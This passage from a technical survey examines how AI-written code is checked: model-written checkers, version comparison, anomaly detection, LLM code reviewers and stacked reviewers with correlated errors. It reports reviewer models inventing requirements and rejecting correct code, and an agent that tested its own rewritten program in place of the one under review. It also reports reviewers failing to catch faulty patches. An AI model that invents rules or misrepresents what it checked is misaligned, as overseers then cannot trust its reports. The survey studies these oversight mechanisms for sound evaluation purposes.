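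A language model can also start from rules that developers have already written in plain language. *ContextCov* (Sharma, 2026) converts a project's instructions for coding agents into checks on the agents' work. For example, if the instructions forbid a certain command, the tool blocks it and shows the agent the rule. On 300 tasks, agents with these checks complied with 88.3% of the rules, compared with 67.0% under the better of two alternatives without them. Sharma deals only with rules that are clear but ignored. A tool cannot reliably enforce an overly vague rule until the rule's author explains what they meant.

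### Whether a misreading carries over into the check

In *On the risk of coding before testing*, Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026) measured how a model's own faulty code affects the tests it writes. They had five language models write solutions to small programming tasks and kept the solutions that ran but gave some wrong answers. When a task had several, they chose the one whose fault was hardest to detect. Each model then wrote tests under different conditions. They counted a fault as detected if a test failed on the faulty code but passed on a correct solution.

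Tests written from the task description alone, in a new conversation, detected 25% of the faults, compared with about 14% when the model wrote them after the faulty code. All five models did worse with access to the code, by 9 to 18 percentage points. Asking the model to reason step by step or to verify its own tests did not remove the difference.

The gap probably comes from the expected results written into the tests. A model that is shown the faulty code tends to write down the result that code produces. The number of tests and the share of code they ran don't explain the gap, since tests written from the description detected the faulty behaviour more frequently than the others even though they often triggered it less.

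The study used small tasks and tests, not monitors for large programs, and detection rates were low partly because the faults chosen were difficult. Still, the result suggests that having the check written in a new conversation, from the requirements and without the code, is an easy precaution. Even then, most faults went undetected, and the study did not establish how many were missed because the check repeated the original misunderstanding.

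FlyCatcher takes a similar precaution by withholding the tested functions' code from the model that writes the checker. But the model does receive the tests, and if a coding agent wrote them from the same misreading as the program, the checker can repeat the error. Validation can also introduce errors. If a correct checker raises an alarm during one of the other tests because the program has a bug, FlyCatcher treats the alarm as the checker's mistake and asks the model to revise the checker until it agrees with the program. Ramp's agents are more exposed to errors in the program because they write their monitors directly from the changed code.

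### Comparing a new version with the old one

When a program already works, its output can be used to check the next version's. Diffy, a tool Twitter introduced in 2015, sends every request to three running copies of a service, one with the new code and two with the old. It compares the new copy's replies with those of one old copy. It also compares the two old copies' replies with each other to measure how much replies vary for harmless reasons, such as timestamps.

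For example, suppose each reply contains a random true-or-false value. The new version then differs from the old one on half of all requests. In half of those cases the two old copies agree, so a tool that judged requests individually would raise a false alarm on a quarter of all requests. Diffy compares totals instead, and because the two old copies also differ from each other half the time, it treats the variation as noise. Twitter's announcement does not report how many bugs the tool caught.

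Refunds need extra care because they have effects outside the program. Sending one refund request to three copies of the service could pay the customer three times. Netflix engineer Javier Fernandez-Ivern recommends that comparison systems control for calls that cannot safely be repeated. Engineers usually connect the extra copies to a stand-in for the payment provider. Facebook (2021) points out that stand-ins reproduce only some of the real system's behaviour, so tests that use them can miss bugs. For example, a stand-in that accepted every refund would hide any difference in how the two versions handle a rejected one.

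The larger difficulty is that developers usually change a program to change what it does. Pradel (2025), in *Regression Testing with a Natural Language Oracle*, measured this with generated tests instead of live traffic. His tool, Testora, has a language model write tests for a proposed change, runs them on the old and new versions, and compares the output. It found differences in 100 of 525 changes to four Python projects. In a separate set of 164 differences that Pradel examined by hand, 139 were intended, so a team that treated every difference as a bug would have been wrong about 85% of the time.

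Testora therefore asks a language model whether each difference matches the description of the change. Of the differences it flagged, 58% were unintended, and it recognised 60% of all the unintended ones. It found 19 real regressions (changes that broke something that had worked). In one, a change meant only to add support for new data types to the scientific library SciPy altered the result of an entropy calculation from 2.3588 to 2.5285. Another 11 changes had accidentally fixed an old bug, which shows that the old version is not always right. *DiffTestGen* (2026) used the same classifier on 70 changes where its tests had revealed differences. The classifier labelled seven as regressions, five of them correctly.

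A code change can alter a program's behaviour in both intended and unintended ways. For example, a developer working on the video downloader yt-dlp added a check that each link worked, to handle broken links better. The check could not process the links' special format, so the program began to reject working links too. Fu, Qi and colleagues (2026) use this case to motivate their tool, ORION, in *Behavioral Regression Detection for Pull Requests via Structured Oracles*. Before generating tests, ORION has a model list which behaviour should change and which should stay the same. When run on 77 changes known to have introduced a regression and 77 good changes, it flagged 49 of the bad ones and 34 of the good ones.

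These comparisons can't check a new feature, because it has no earlier version to compare with. ORION doesn't count a test of a new function as evidence of a regression unless the test also reveals a failure in existing behaviour. If an agent builds the shop's first refund service, comparison can begin only with the second version. If both versions have the same defect, the comparison won't reveal it.

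### Flagging unusual behaviour

Statistical anomaly detection flags values outside a quantity's normal range, so it needs neither an older version of the service nor a rule about refunds. The monitor records a quantity, such as the refund amount or the response time, while the service seems to work, and estimates how much that quantity normally varies. If the values follow a bell curve, a limit of 3.3 standard deviations on either side of the average flags about 0.1% of normal requests.

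That sounds like a low rate of false alarms, but faults are usually much rarer than normal requests. Suppose a service handles 1 million requests a day, 10 of which are faulty. The detector flags 90% of the faulty requests and 0.1% of the good ones:

| | Faulty | Good | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 9 | 1,000 | 1,009 |
| Not flagged | 1 | 998,990 | 998,991 |
| Total | 10 | 999,990 | 1,000,000 |

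Only 9 of the 1,009 alarms are real, or 0.9%. In general, if p is the share of requests that are faulty, d the share of faulty requests that the detector flags and f the share of good requests that it flags, then:

share of alarms that are real = dp / (dp + f(1 − p))

Better detection barely changes this result. A detector that caught all 10 faulty requests would still raise 1,000 false alarms. For half of the alarms to be real, f would have to fall from 0.1% to about 0.0009%, or 9 false alarms per million good requests. A wider limit would reduce false alarms but let more faults through.

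The researchers who inspected PyMOP's alarms needed about 50 minutes for each one. At that rate, inspecting 1,009 alarms a day would take 840 hours, the full working time of more than 100 people. Grouping alarms by cause would reduce the work, but a person or a program would still have to recognise which alarms belong together.

The same calculation applies to other checkers. If FlyCatcher's rate of 31 false alarms per million calls held for this service, with one call per request, it would raise a manageable 31 or so false alarms a day, though its checkers would probably catch far fewer than nine of the ten faults. Half of the changes in ORION's benchmark were bad, and its warnings would be less reliable where bad changes are rarer. If only 50 of 1,000 changes introduced a regression, ORION would, at its benchmark rates, flag about 32 of them along with about 420 good changes, so 93% of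 its warnings would be false.

Anomaly detection also assumes that wrong behaviour looks unusual. A $9,000 refund for a cancelled office order may be rare but correct, while an incorrect $119 refund looks like thousands of others. If a fault was present from the first day, it is part of the history used to define normal behaviour. An engineer still has to choose what to measure, which period to learn from and where to set the threshold for an alert.

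### Which of these would catch defect C

Any of the four approaches could detect the wrong tax rate, but only under particular conditions.

| Approach | What it would need |
|---|---|
| Inferred invariants | The log contains the tax rate on the purchase date, and learning ends before the rate changes |
| Model-written check | The model derives the correct rule from the requirements or from a test |
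| Version comparison | A correct older version exists, and the requests include a refund for a purchase made before a rate change |
| Anomaly detection | Someone has chosen a quantity that the defect visibly changes |

Whether the model-written check catches the $119 refund depends on how the model generalises from the tests. Suppose the only relevant test buys the jacket for $120 and returns it for $120, with no change in the tax rate. The model could write a checker that requires a full return to refund what the customer paid, which would catch the error. It could also write one that requires the refund to equal the price plus tax at today's rate, which would miss it. Both checkers pass validation as long as no other test changes the rate. If the coding agent has written a test that changes the rate and requires a refund at today's rate, validation will reject the correct checker.

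Anomaly detection would miss the defect if it tracked refund amounts. It could catch the defect if it tracked the refund as a share of the payment on fully returned orders. That share would have been exactly 1 until the rate changed, so a value of 0.992 would stand out. But an engineer who thought of measuring that share could instead write a rule that the two amounts must be equal, which needs no statistics. A detector that kept updating its baseline would also soon stop flagging the smaller refunds.

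Version comparison is the best option if the agent is replacing a refund service that already works. The team can replay stored requests through both versions before release, including refunds for purchases made under an earlier tax rate. On live traffic, the other three approaches can detect the defect only after the rate changes and a customer returns something bought before the change.

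## Using a language model to review the code

The checks described so far compare a program with something specific, such as a written rule, an older version or a record of normal behaviour. A *reviewer model*, a language model that checks code written by itself or another model, can compare the code with the request itself. Given the refund service's code and the instruction "give customers back what they paid, including tax", it may flag that the code looks up today's tax rate, even though nobody has listed that mistake. It also runs before release, so it can catch a defect before any customer is affected.

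Many teams already use language models to review code. In a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders, 47% said their organisations rely on AI coding agents to review code that those agents wrote (Kerner, *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*, 2026). CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, sponsored the survey. According to GitHub's *60 million Copilot code reviews and counting*, Copilot accounts for more than one in five code reviews on GitHub.

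### What the reviewer receives and what its verdict triggers

The simplest reviewer receives the request and the *diff*, a list of the lines that changed. This is fast, but the model doesn't see the rest of the program. Most current products also let the model open other files, and some let it run the code. GitHub's reviewer also reads linked issues, which helps it flag code that looks reasonable on its own but doesn't meet the project's requirements.

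A training course by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, shows why such documents matter. In its example, part of an insurer's website fetches a customer's claim again every time the page redraws. The project's written plan requires the page to keep a saved copy, because the older system behind it allows only 50 requests a second. A reviewer that read only the diff would have no reason to object to the repeated requests.

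The reviewer returns either a verdict, such as "pass", "fail" or "uncertain", or a list of comments ranked by severity. Some teams let the verdict block a merge, while others treat it as advice. The Claude Code team at Anthropic combines automated tests and AI review with human approval that depends on a change's risk, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Outlines its AI-Powered Code Review Process for Claude Code* (2026).

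A rejection can also go straight to another agent. Imbue's *How AI code review can make correct code worse* (2026) describes a trial in which one agent wrote code, a second reviewed it and a third acted on the comments. The reviewer raised legitimate issues, but a weaker model in the third role sometimes changed more than the comments called for and damaged correct code. The average score across all tasks did not change significantly.

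### Ninety Django patches

In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Shen and colleagues measured how well reviewer models detect wrong patches that have already passed a project's tests. They used the 90 Django patches whose labels they had rechecked, 55 of them wrong and 35 correct. Three Claude 5.5 models reviewed every patch: Opus, the most capable, and the cheaper Sonnet and Haiku. Each model worked at low, medium and high effort, a setting that controls how much work it does before answering, for a total of 810 reviews. They had published their plan for the Opus reviews in advance, but the Sonnet and Haiku results are exploratory.

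The reviewer received the issue text and a copy of the Django code with the patch applied. It could read files, run commands and write its own tests, but it had no internet access and could not see the official fix or the scoring tests. Its instructions allowed it to fail a patch only for an unmet requirement or a functional defect that mattered, not for poor style.

| Model | Effort | Wrong patches accepted | Correct patches rejected | Cost per review |
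|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus | low | 37 of 55 (67%) | 2 of 35 (6%) | $0.044 |
| Opus | medium | 26 (47%) | 2 (6%) | $0.095 |
| Opus | high | 25 (45%) | 2 (6%) | $0.120 |
| Sonnet | low | 36 (65%) | 2 (6%) | $0.023 |
| Sonnet | medium | 33 (60%) | 3 (9%) | $0.027 |
| Sonnet | high | 27 (49%) | 3 (9%) | $0.047 |
| Haiku | low | 43 (78%) | 2 (6%) | $0.002 |
| Haiku | medium | 35 (64%) | 7 (20%) | $0.004 |
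| Haiku | high | 28 (51%) | 4 (11%) | $0.008 |

Every model missed fewer wrong patches with more effort. Opus caught 11 more wrong patches at medium effort than at low, at an extra cost of $0.41 for each additional one caught. At high effort it caught only one more than at medium, for an extra $2.30, while Sonnet and Haiku still improved considerably at that step. At low effort, Opus accepted 18 patches without producing any reasoning first, and six of those were wrong.

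When Opus reviewed 20 of the patches again at high effort, none of its verdicts changed. With only 20 repeats, the true rate of changed verdicts could be as high as about 16%.

How much such a gate helps depends on how many incoming patches are wrong. Let w be that share, m the reviewer's miss rate and f its false alarm rate. Then:

share of accepted patches that are correct = (1 − w)(1 − f) / ((1 − w)(1 − f) + wm)

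Of the Django patches that pass the benchmark's original tests, 16.7% fail the stronger *SWE-ABS* tests. Without a reviewer, then, 83.3% of the patches a team merged would be correct. With Opus at high effort, the share rises to about 91%. For 1,000 patches, the figures work out as follows:

| | Wrong | Correct | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 76 | 785 | 861 |
| Rejected | 91 | 48 | 139 |
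| Total | 167 | 833 | 1,000 |

The reviews would cost about $120, or $1.30 for each wrong patch stopped. Someone would also have to handle 139 rejections, about a third of them mistaken. Haiku at high effort would cost $8 and stop 82 wrong patches, but would also reject 95 correct ones.

The main caveat is that 32 of the wrong patches failed on behaviour the issue may never have required, so accepting them may have been reasonable. These patches account for 17 of Opus's 25 apparent misses at high effort. Without them, Opus accepted 13 of the remaining 23 wrong patches at low effort and 8 at high effort, and the difference is no longer statistically significant. The issue clearly required the tested behaviour for only six patches, and Opus accepted one of those at high effort. Opus itself judged what the issues required, and no person checked its judgements.

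In 111 of the 290 reviews that accepted a wrong patch, the reviewer described the defect but treated it as unimportant or outside the scope of the issue. Of the 27 rejections of correct patches, 18 pointed to a real defect that the official fix shares. Language models did this classification too.

Shen and colleagues also tested whether Opus had memorised the official fixes, which are public. Given only the text of each issue, Opus reproduced the full fix for 38 of 67 issues, not counting lines already in the text. When reviewing at high effort, it accepted 57% of the wrong patches for these issues, compared with 31% for the others. It may have accepted patches because they resembled the fix it had memorised, or those issues may have been harder to review. Either way, the rates could be different for a company's private code.

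Two of the three researchers work on Trust My Bot, a product that uses this kind of review gate. Their conclusion that no setting makes the gate strong runs against their own interest.

### Reviewers that reject correct code

On other kinds of code, reviewer models make the opposite mistake. *RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) tested 12 models on Verilog, a language for designing computer chips. The benchmark contains 114 pairs of short modules. Each pair shares a specification, and simulation confirms that one module is correct and the other is not. The models saw one module at a time and could not run it.

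Eleven of the 12 models missed at most 3.5% of the faulty modules, but the share of correct modules they rejected ranged from 2% to 59%. Some of these rejections came from misunderstanding Verilog's rules, and others from requirements the model had invented, for example about timing or how the circuit should reset. A low miss rate alone therefore doesn't make a model a reliable reviewer. GPT-4.1 missed only 1.8% of the faulty modules but rejected 58.8% of the correct ones. Models also sometimes flagged a faulty module for the wrong reason. Llama 3.3 70B flagged 74% of the faulty modules but identified the actual defect in only 41%.

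When the answer format put the verdict before the reason, models sometimes gave a verdict and then reasoned to the opposite conclusion. Mahmud found 15 such responses. Putting the reason first raised the accuracy of three weaker models by 8 percentage points on average. Also instructing them to trace the circuit's logic step by step brought the total gain to between 11 and 16 points, but that instruction had no effect when the verdict came first. Models that already reason at length before answering improved little.

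Asking a language model to explain the fault and propose a fix can also increase false alarms. Jin and Chen reported that this raised the share of correct programs rejected from 41.9% to 60.7%, averaged over their models and benchmarks. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (Farrag, 2026) repeated the study with six newer models on short Python and Java programs. False alarms rose from 10.6% when the models gave only a verdict to 16.0% when they added an explanation and a fix. The models missed about 1% of the faulty programs under either prompt.

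Even those false alarm rates were overestimates, because many of the programs labelled correct contained bugs. One of the original benchmarks defined its tests but never ran them. Farrag fixed this and excluded the programs that failed, then found another 79 that had passed the stricter tests but gave wrong results on valid inputs. Correcting the labels lowered the false alarm rates to 3.7% and 5.9%. These may be slightly too low, since Farrag looked for hidden bugs mainly in programs that a reviewer had rejected.

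Asking for explanations and fixes can be worth the extra false alarms. When a reviewer correctly rejected a faulty program, its proposed fix passed the tests 93.1% of the time. Farrag estimates that for every 100 programs, 10 of them faulty, this would add two false alarms and provide nine working repairs. But a team should not apply the fixes automatically. Of the fixes proposed for programs still labeled correct after a check of the labels, 28.9% broke the program or did not run.

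| Study | Code under review | Wrong code accepted | Correct code rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mahmud | Verilog modules that fail simulation | 0–26% | 2–59% |
| Farrag | Short programs that fail their tests | about 1% | 4–16% |
| Shen and colleagues | Django patches that had passed their tests | 45–78% | 6–20% |

The material under review probably explains this spread in miss rates. Differences between models cannot, because the same model, Claude Haiku 5.5, missed at most 3.5% of the faulty Verilog modules but accepted at least 51% of the wrong Django patches. A Verilog module or a short Python function comes with a description of everything it should do, and the faulty versions fail ordinary tests. A Django issue describes one change to a large program, and tests had already removed the patches with obvious faults. The Django figures are therefore the better guide for a team that wants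 a reviewer to catch faults that its tests miss.

Benchmarks built from planted bugs can also make reviewers look better than they are. On 42 of the Verilog designs, Mahmud compared real mistakes by language models with planted ones, such as a swapped operator. The reviewers missed 28 of 504 real bugs and 9 of 504 planted ones.

### Tools and evidence

A reviewer that reads a plausible patch may overlook what is missing from it. *Groundability, Not Scale Alone* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Django, where a search option should accept only True and False. An agent added a check that rejects any value "not in (True, False)" and wrote a test for it. But Python treats the number 1 as equal to True, so the program still accepts 1. Running a test with the value 1 exposes the error immediately.

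Guo and colleagues studied how far such evidence can compensate for a weak reviewer. They collected 154 attempts by an agent based on GPT-5.4 to resolve real issues. Of these, 101 failed the official tests, most often because something was missing. Six older or smaller models then judged the attempts based on different kinds of evidence.

In a preliminary set, the smallest reviewer, Llama 3.1 8B, was given only the patches and accepted all nine that had missing behaviour. When the researchers added an organised but unchecked summary of the changes, requirements and possible gaps, the reviewers rejected more patches, both defective and acceptable. On 122 further attempts, GPT-4.1 caught 69% of the defects but also rejected 62% of the acceptable patches. When the evidence included the official test results, GPT-4.1 judged all 122 correctly, and Llama 3.1 8B caught 98% of the defects without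 rejecting any acceptable patches.

The official tests had also determined which patches counted as defective, so the reviewers practically had the answer once they saw the results. The experiment shows that even a small model can usually act on decisive evidence, but not where a team would get that evidence for new code. Small models also misread it occasionally, rejecting patches for failing tests that the report showed they had passed. Guo and colleagues recommend that when a check gives a clear result, an ordinary program should act on it without a model's interpretation.

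They then built a version that a team could use. A language model wrote a test for each issue, and the system kept the test only if it failed on the program before the patch. If neither this test nor an automatic search for errors was conclusive, Llama 3.1 8B reviewed the patch. On 121 attempts, the system caught 76% of the defects, but it also rejected 66% of the acceptable patches. A generated test was useful mainly when the patched program failed it, in which case the patch was defective 82% of the time. When the program passed, the patch was acceptable only 30% of the time, barely above the 26% rate for all patches in the set.

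Farrag's results also suggest that evidence helps only if it is relevant to the point in doubt. Showing reviewers the results of running the program on the examples in its requirements reduced false alarms by 1.5 percentage points, but with corrected labels the effect was too small to distinguish from zero.

A reviewer that is allowed to run code may still test the wrong program. In a separate trial, Farrag let a coding agent based on GPT-6.2 Astra run the programs it reviewed. It ran commands in 171 of 300 reviews. In 168 of these, it first replaced the program with its own corrected version and ran only that, not the original. The agent caught all 157 faulty programs but also rejected 26 of the 143 correct ones, or 18%.

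*A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPT-5 caught more critical issues, with fewer false alarms, when it had access to the whole code base and could run code. OpenAI tested the reviewer on recent changes to popular open-source projects, where much of the relevant information lies outside the diff.

### What the companies report about their own reviewers

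Companies that sell code review publish their own figures, mostly on how developers respond to comments. *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that 54% of the company's pull requests now receive substantive review comments, up from 16%. Its engineers mark fewer than 1% of the findings as incorrect. On changes of more than 1,000 lines, 84% of reviews find something, with an average of 7.5 issues. Anthropic leaves the decision to approve a pull request to people.

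An average review takes about 20 minutes and costs $15 to $25, more than 100 times as much as Opus at high effort cost in the Django study. The product uses several agents to examine each change, and the changes can be much larger than a benchmark patch. According to an Anthropic help page, a team can also have the review run again each time a developer uploads new work. Reviewing a pull request with five uploads would then cost roughly $75 to $125.

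According to OpenAI's figures from late 2025, its reviewer commented on 36% of the pull requests written entirely by its coding agent. Of those comments, 46% led to a change in the code, compared with 53% of comments on pull requests written by people. GitHub reports that its reviewer gives actionable feedback in 71% of reviews, with about five comments per review, and makes no comments in the other 29%.

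None of these figures measures how often the reviewer misses a problem, because engineers can only mark comments that it made. The 1% figure may also understate false alarms, because engineers can ignore a bad comment without marking it as wrong.

OpenAI openly accepts some extra misses in exchange for fewer false alarms. Trębacz and colleagues argue that developers stop using a tool that bothers them too often. Engineers at the software company Datadog, for example, ignored earlier AI reviewers because the suggestions were too shallow or too noisy, according to a customer story by OpenAI. Trębacz and colleagues therefore want a comment to appear only if its expected value is positive:

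P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm > 0

Suppose that a correct comment saves an hour, that checking any comment takes 10 minutes, and that a false alarm wastes another 10. If p is the chance that the comment is correct, the condition becomes 60p − 10 − 10(1 − p) > 0, so the reviewer should comment only if p is above about 29%. If catching the bug could save the company a week, the threshold would be far lower. A reviewer with a single threshold for all code will fail to report some unlikely but very damaging faults. Trębacz and colleagues also warn that teams may come to treat a review without comments as a guarantee of safety.

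Anthropic has published one figure on outcomes. *Claude Reviewing Claude* (paddo, 2026) reports that from June to September 2026, the number of pull requests merged by Anthropic's Claude Code team more than doubled, while the share it later had to undo fell by more than 40%. This is encouraging, but the AI reviewer was only one of several safeguards, and the coding models may have improved over the same months. A team also undoes only the changes whose faults it has noticed. Meanwhile, products are moving from one reviewer to several, and GitHub now offers a version with eight agents (Pogorelec, *GitHub Copilot brings multiple AI reviewers to the same code change*, 2026).

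### What a reviewer can know without being told

Someone has to specify a monitor's properties before the run. This is only partly true of a reviewer model, because its training data included a vast number of programs, bug reports and fixes. Its prompt doesn't need to state that a missing field can crash a service or that two partial refunds can exceed a payment. The model would have a fair chance of finding defects A and B in the refund service even if the shop's engineers had never considered either problem.

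Whether the reviewer can catch defect C depends on the wording of the request. If the shop asked for a service that returns "what the customer paid, including tax", a refund of $119 on a $120 payment clearly violates it. If the shop asked for one that refunds "the price plus tax", either tax rate fits. The reviewer must then rely on general knowledge of how refunds are taxed, which may not apply in the shop's country. If the shop has an unwritten policy, such as also refunding loyal customers' delivery fees, general knowledge won't reveal that the code ignores it.

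The O'Reilly article about the bus app calls this limit the "intent ceiling". It also shows how a reviewer can use intentions that people stated long ago and then forgot. Its author had an AI tool collect requirements for Gson, a widely used Java library that reads structured data, from years of public discussion among its users. One requirement was that Gson should reject data in which the same key appears twice, but the tool found that Gson accepted such data if the first value was null. Thousands of tests and many code reviews had missed this bug. A failing test confirmed it, and the project accepted the fix.

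When an intention is missing, a reviewer has to guess. If it assumes too little, it accepts a patch that the project's developers would reject, which may account for many of the misses on the Django patches. It can also reject correct code for breaking a rule that nobody made, as the models did with Verilog. More effort or a better model can improve the guess, but neither can make the decision for the shop.

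One sentence in the request, such as "refund tax at the rate on the purchase date", would remove the doubt about defect C. Writing it takes much less work than writing a formal property, since nobody has to define events or choose where to insert a check. But someone still has to think of it, and the reviewer may still overlook the mistake. An engineer can also turn the sentence into a property for a monitor to check on every refund.

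## Stacking several language models as checkers

Even the best setting in the Django study accepted 45% of the wrong patches. Adding a second and third reviewer could catch some of the wrong patches that the first missed. Three reviews by Opus at high effort would cost about $0.36 per patch, less than an engineer is paid for a minute of work.

In *The End of Code Review* (2026), the software researcher Martin Monperrus recommends stacking checkers as the main protection against AI reviewers that silently approve faulty code. Several independent agents, possibly with different models and prompts, would all have to approve a change before it is merged. He concedes that a model family reviewing its own code may miss the same kinds of vulnerability it tends to write. The value of a stack therefore depends on how often its agents miss the same faults.

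### Four layouts

- **Repetition:** the same model reviews a patch several times, and the team combines the verdicts by some rule.
- **Vote:** different models review the patch separately, and the majority decides.
- **Chain:** any reviewer can reject, so a patch passes only if all of them approve it. This is what Monperrus proposes.
- **Checking the checker:** a second model examines the first one's objections and can dismiss them.

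These layouts affect misses and false alarms differently. Suppose that each reviewer accepts a share m of the wrong patches and rejects a share f of the correct ones, and that the reviewers' errors are independent. A chain of k reviewers then accepts mᵏ of the wrong patches and rejects 1 − (1 − f)ᵏ of the correct ones. A majority of three accepts a wrong patch with probability 3m²(1 − m) + m³. If a second model has to confirm every rejection, 1 − (1 − m)² of the wrong patches get through. With m = 45% and f = 6%, roughly the rates for Opus at high effort, the results are:

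| Layout | Wrong patches accepted | Correct patches rejected |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 45% | 6% |
| Chain of three | 9% | 17% |
| Majority vote of three | 43% | 1% |
| Second model confirms each rejection | 70% | 0.4% |

Voting hardly reduces misses here because each reviewer catches a wrong patch only slightly more than half the time. If each reviewer missed 60% of wrong patches, voting would raise the miss rate to 65%. *Refute-or-Promote* (Agarwal, 2026) cites a related result by Jain and colleagues, whose model judges recognised 96% of valid outputs but fewer than 25% of invalid ones. Letting a minority of judges veto an output worked twice as well as an ensemble of 14 models.

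Checking the checker and voting are ways to reduce false alarms. A team that wants to catch more faults needs a chain.

### How far a chain can go

The 9% in the table is the best case for a chain of three reviewers, assuming they don't tend to make opposite errors. If their errors coincide completely, the second and third reviewers repeat the first one's verdicts, and 45% of the wrong patches still pass.

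For a case in between, assume that 30% of the wrong patches are invisible to every reviewer, perhaps because the request leaves out the requirement they break. The 30% is an assumption for illustration, not a measurement. Each reviewer still misses 45% overall, so its miss rate q on the other patches satisfies 0.30 + 0.70q = 0.45, which gives q ≈ 0.21. If the misses on those patches are independent, a chain of k reviewers accepts this share of the wrong patches:

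0.30 + 0.70qᵏ

| Reviewers | Accepted if independent | Accepted if 30% are invisible | Correct patches rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 45% | 6% |
| 2 | 20% | 33% | 12% |
| 3 | 9% | 31% | 17% |
| 5 | 2% | 30% | 27% |
| 10 | 0.03% | 30% | 46% |

About 31% of the wrong patches pass a chain of three reviewers. Adding more reviewers cannot bring this below 30%, but it keeps increasing the number of false alarms. If 167 of 1,000 incoming patches are wrong, as in the Django figures, the chain of three stops 24 more wrong patches than a single reviewer but also rejects 91 more correct ones. The last column assumes that false alarms are independent, so it is probably too high for real reviewers, which often wrongly reject the same patches.

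Reviewers can miss the same wrong patches even if every patch has some chance of being caught. Suppose each reviewer misses half of the wrong patches 80% of the time and the other half 10% of the time. The average miss rate is again 45%, but a chain of three accepts (0.8³ + 0.1³) / 2, or about 26%, of the wrong patches. This is far more than 9%, even though the reviewers work independently on each patch, because some patches are hard for all of them.

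### Lessons from N-version programming

Engineers faced the same question about programs decades before language models. In *N-version programming*, separate teams write programs to the same specification. The system runs them all and uses the majority's output, so a fault in one program does no harm. But if two of three refund services make the same mistake of applying today's tax rate, the system pays the customer $119, even though the third service correctly calculated $120.

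John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the idea in 1986. They had 27 students at two universities independently write their own versions of a program that decides, from radar data, whether to launch a missile interceptor. Over a million random inputs, multiple programs failed on the same input far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent. A later analysis attributed most of the shared failures to a few kinds of fault, especially in geometric calculations.

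Defenders of the method replied that several versions can be useful even if they aren't independent. Hatton argued that they could still improve reliability, and Littlewood and Miller argued that different development methods might make the faults more varied.

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) have since tested both sides' claims with coding agents. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, they gave the 1986 specification to five agent systems running 23 models and asked for programs in Python, Rust and Pascal. Of the 69 attempts, 48 produced a program that passed 200 random tests. They ran these 48 programs on a million inputs and compared the results with a reference program's.

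If the programs failed independently, at least two would be expected to fail on the same input for 115 of the million inputs, but the researchers counted 429. The expected count is based on each program's own failure rate. These rates give the probability P₀ that no program fails on an input and the probability P₁ that exactly one does, so the probability that at least two fail is 1 − P₀ − P₁.

Most of the failures came from two similar requirements about the smallest circle that contains three points. Many programs instead calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which is sometimes larger. Using another programming language often made no difference. Of the 146 pairs of programs in different languages where both programs failed at least once, 81 failed on exactly the same inputs.

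Voting still helped when Ron and colleagues simulated all 17,296 possible groups of three programs. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group, and 68% of the groups never failed, compared with 56% of single programs.

The drop in the average overstates the benefit of voting for a typical program. One program, with 10,469 failures, accounts for more than half of all the single-program failures, and a vote easily overrules a program that is wrong alone. The groups that failed averaged about 416 failures, close to the maximum of 419, which suggests that voting prevented almost no failures when two of the three programs shared the main mistake.

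A single specification with one notorious piece of geometry is a narrow test. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) used 224 programming contest problems, twelve models, five languages and three prompt styles. It excluded problems too easy or too hard to distinguish the models, and programs that failed any of three basic tests.

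If one program fails Fᵢ of T tests, another fails Fⱼ, and their failures are independent, the predicted number of shared failures is FᵢFⱼ/T. For example, two programs that fail 4 and 5 of 20 tests should share one failure on average. The overlap was significantly larger than predicted in 66% of the pairs, and in 72% of pairs on edge cases, such as inputs of the maximum permitted size.

Nogueira and colleagues then measured how much of the possible benefit a majority vote achieved:

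effectiveness = (reliability of the vote − average reliability of its members) / (reliability expected under independence − average reliability of its members)

A value of 1 means that the vote gained as much as independent programs would have, and 0 means that it gained nothing.

| Group | Three programs | Five programs |
|---|---|---|
| All combinations | 0.43 | 0.44 |
| Same model | 0.27 | 0.24 |
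| Different models | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Same prompt style | 0.41 | 0.42 |
| Different prompt styles | 0.44 | 0.44 |

Reliability rose from 88% for one program to 90% for three and 91% for five. Using several models helped much more than giving one model several different prompts. The choice of models also mattered. Groups drawn from GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.0 Flash, the pair whose failures overlapped least, reached an effectiveness of 0.59 with three programs and 0.69 with five.

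No combination was more reliable than the best single model, GPT-OSS, which solved 98% of its problems. The most reliable pair reached 97%. This difference matters less if a team cannot tell beforehand which model will be best on its own code, since a vote protects the team from choosing a poor one.

Programs can also share a mistake but fail in different ways. For one problem, 34 faulty programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most used totals such as the grid's size to judge whether values on a grid were connected, ignoring how the values were arranged. The twelve models were mostly small or a few generations old, and contest problems have much clearer requirements than ordinary software. The researchers consider clear requirements a best case for independence, because ambiguity gives programs another reason to fail together.

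### Whether different models share blind spots

Studies of models as judges suggest the same thing, although judging a program is a different task from writing one. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) provides the broadest evidence, comparing more than 350 models, mainly on multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard, when two models both answered a question wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they chose randomly among the three wrong options. On another leaderboard, with more options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%.

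Models from the same company agreed more often on wrong answers, and so did more accurate models, even from different companies. If that holds for code review, replacing every reviewer with a better one would reduce misses, but the remaining ones would overlap more. Nogueira and colleagues found the opposite for written programs, where the strongest models had the most distinctive failures. The two studies measured different things, and neither tested models reviewing code. The chain formula requires the rate at which two reviewers are both wrong about the same patch. The 60% figure cannot be used there, because two reviewers that both wrongly accept a patch always give the same answer.

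Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured exactly this for another task. Nine models from seven families judged how two sentences were related, for example whether one followed from the other. The majority view of 100 people served as the right answer. The average correlation φ between two models' errors was 0.39, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means that they err on exactly the same items. A formula from survey statistics converts this into a number of independent votes:

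effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

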